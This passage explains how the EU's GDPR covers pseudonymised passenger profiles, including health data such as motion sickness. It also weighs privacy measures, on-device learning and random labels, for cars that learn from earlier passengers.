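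The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation applies to a profile linked to an identifiable person, even if the profile is stored under a pseudonym. It gives people the right to see this data and, in many circumstances, to have it deleted. It also sets stricter conditions for health data, which may well include a record of motion sickness.

A company could reduce the risk by keeping the weights on the user's phone and deleting the comparisons after learning from them. But for its cars to learn from earlier passengers, the company has to keep track of which answers came from the same person. It could use random labels instead of names, though the results from *DriveDNA* suggest that labels offer little protection if they are still linked to detailed recordings of people's own driving.
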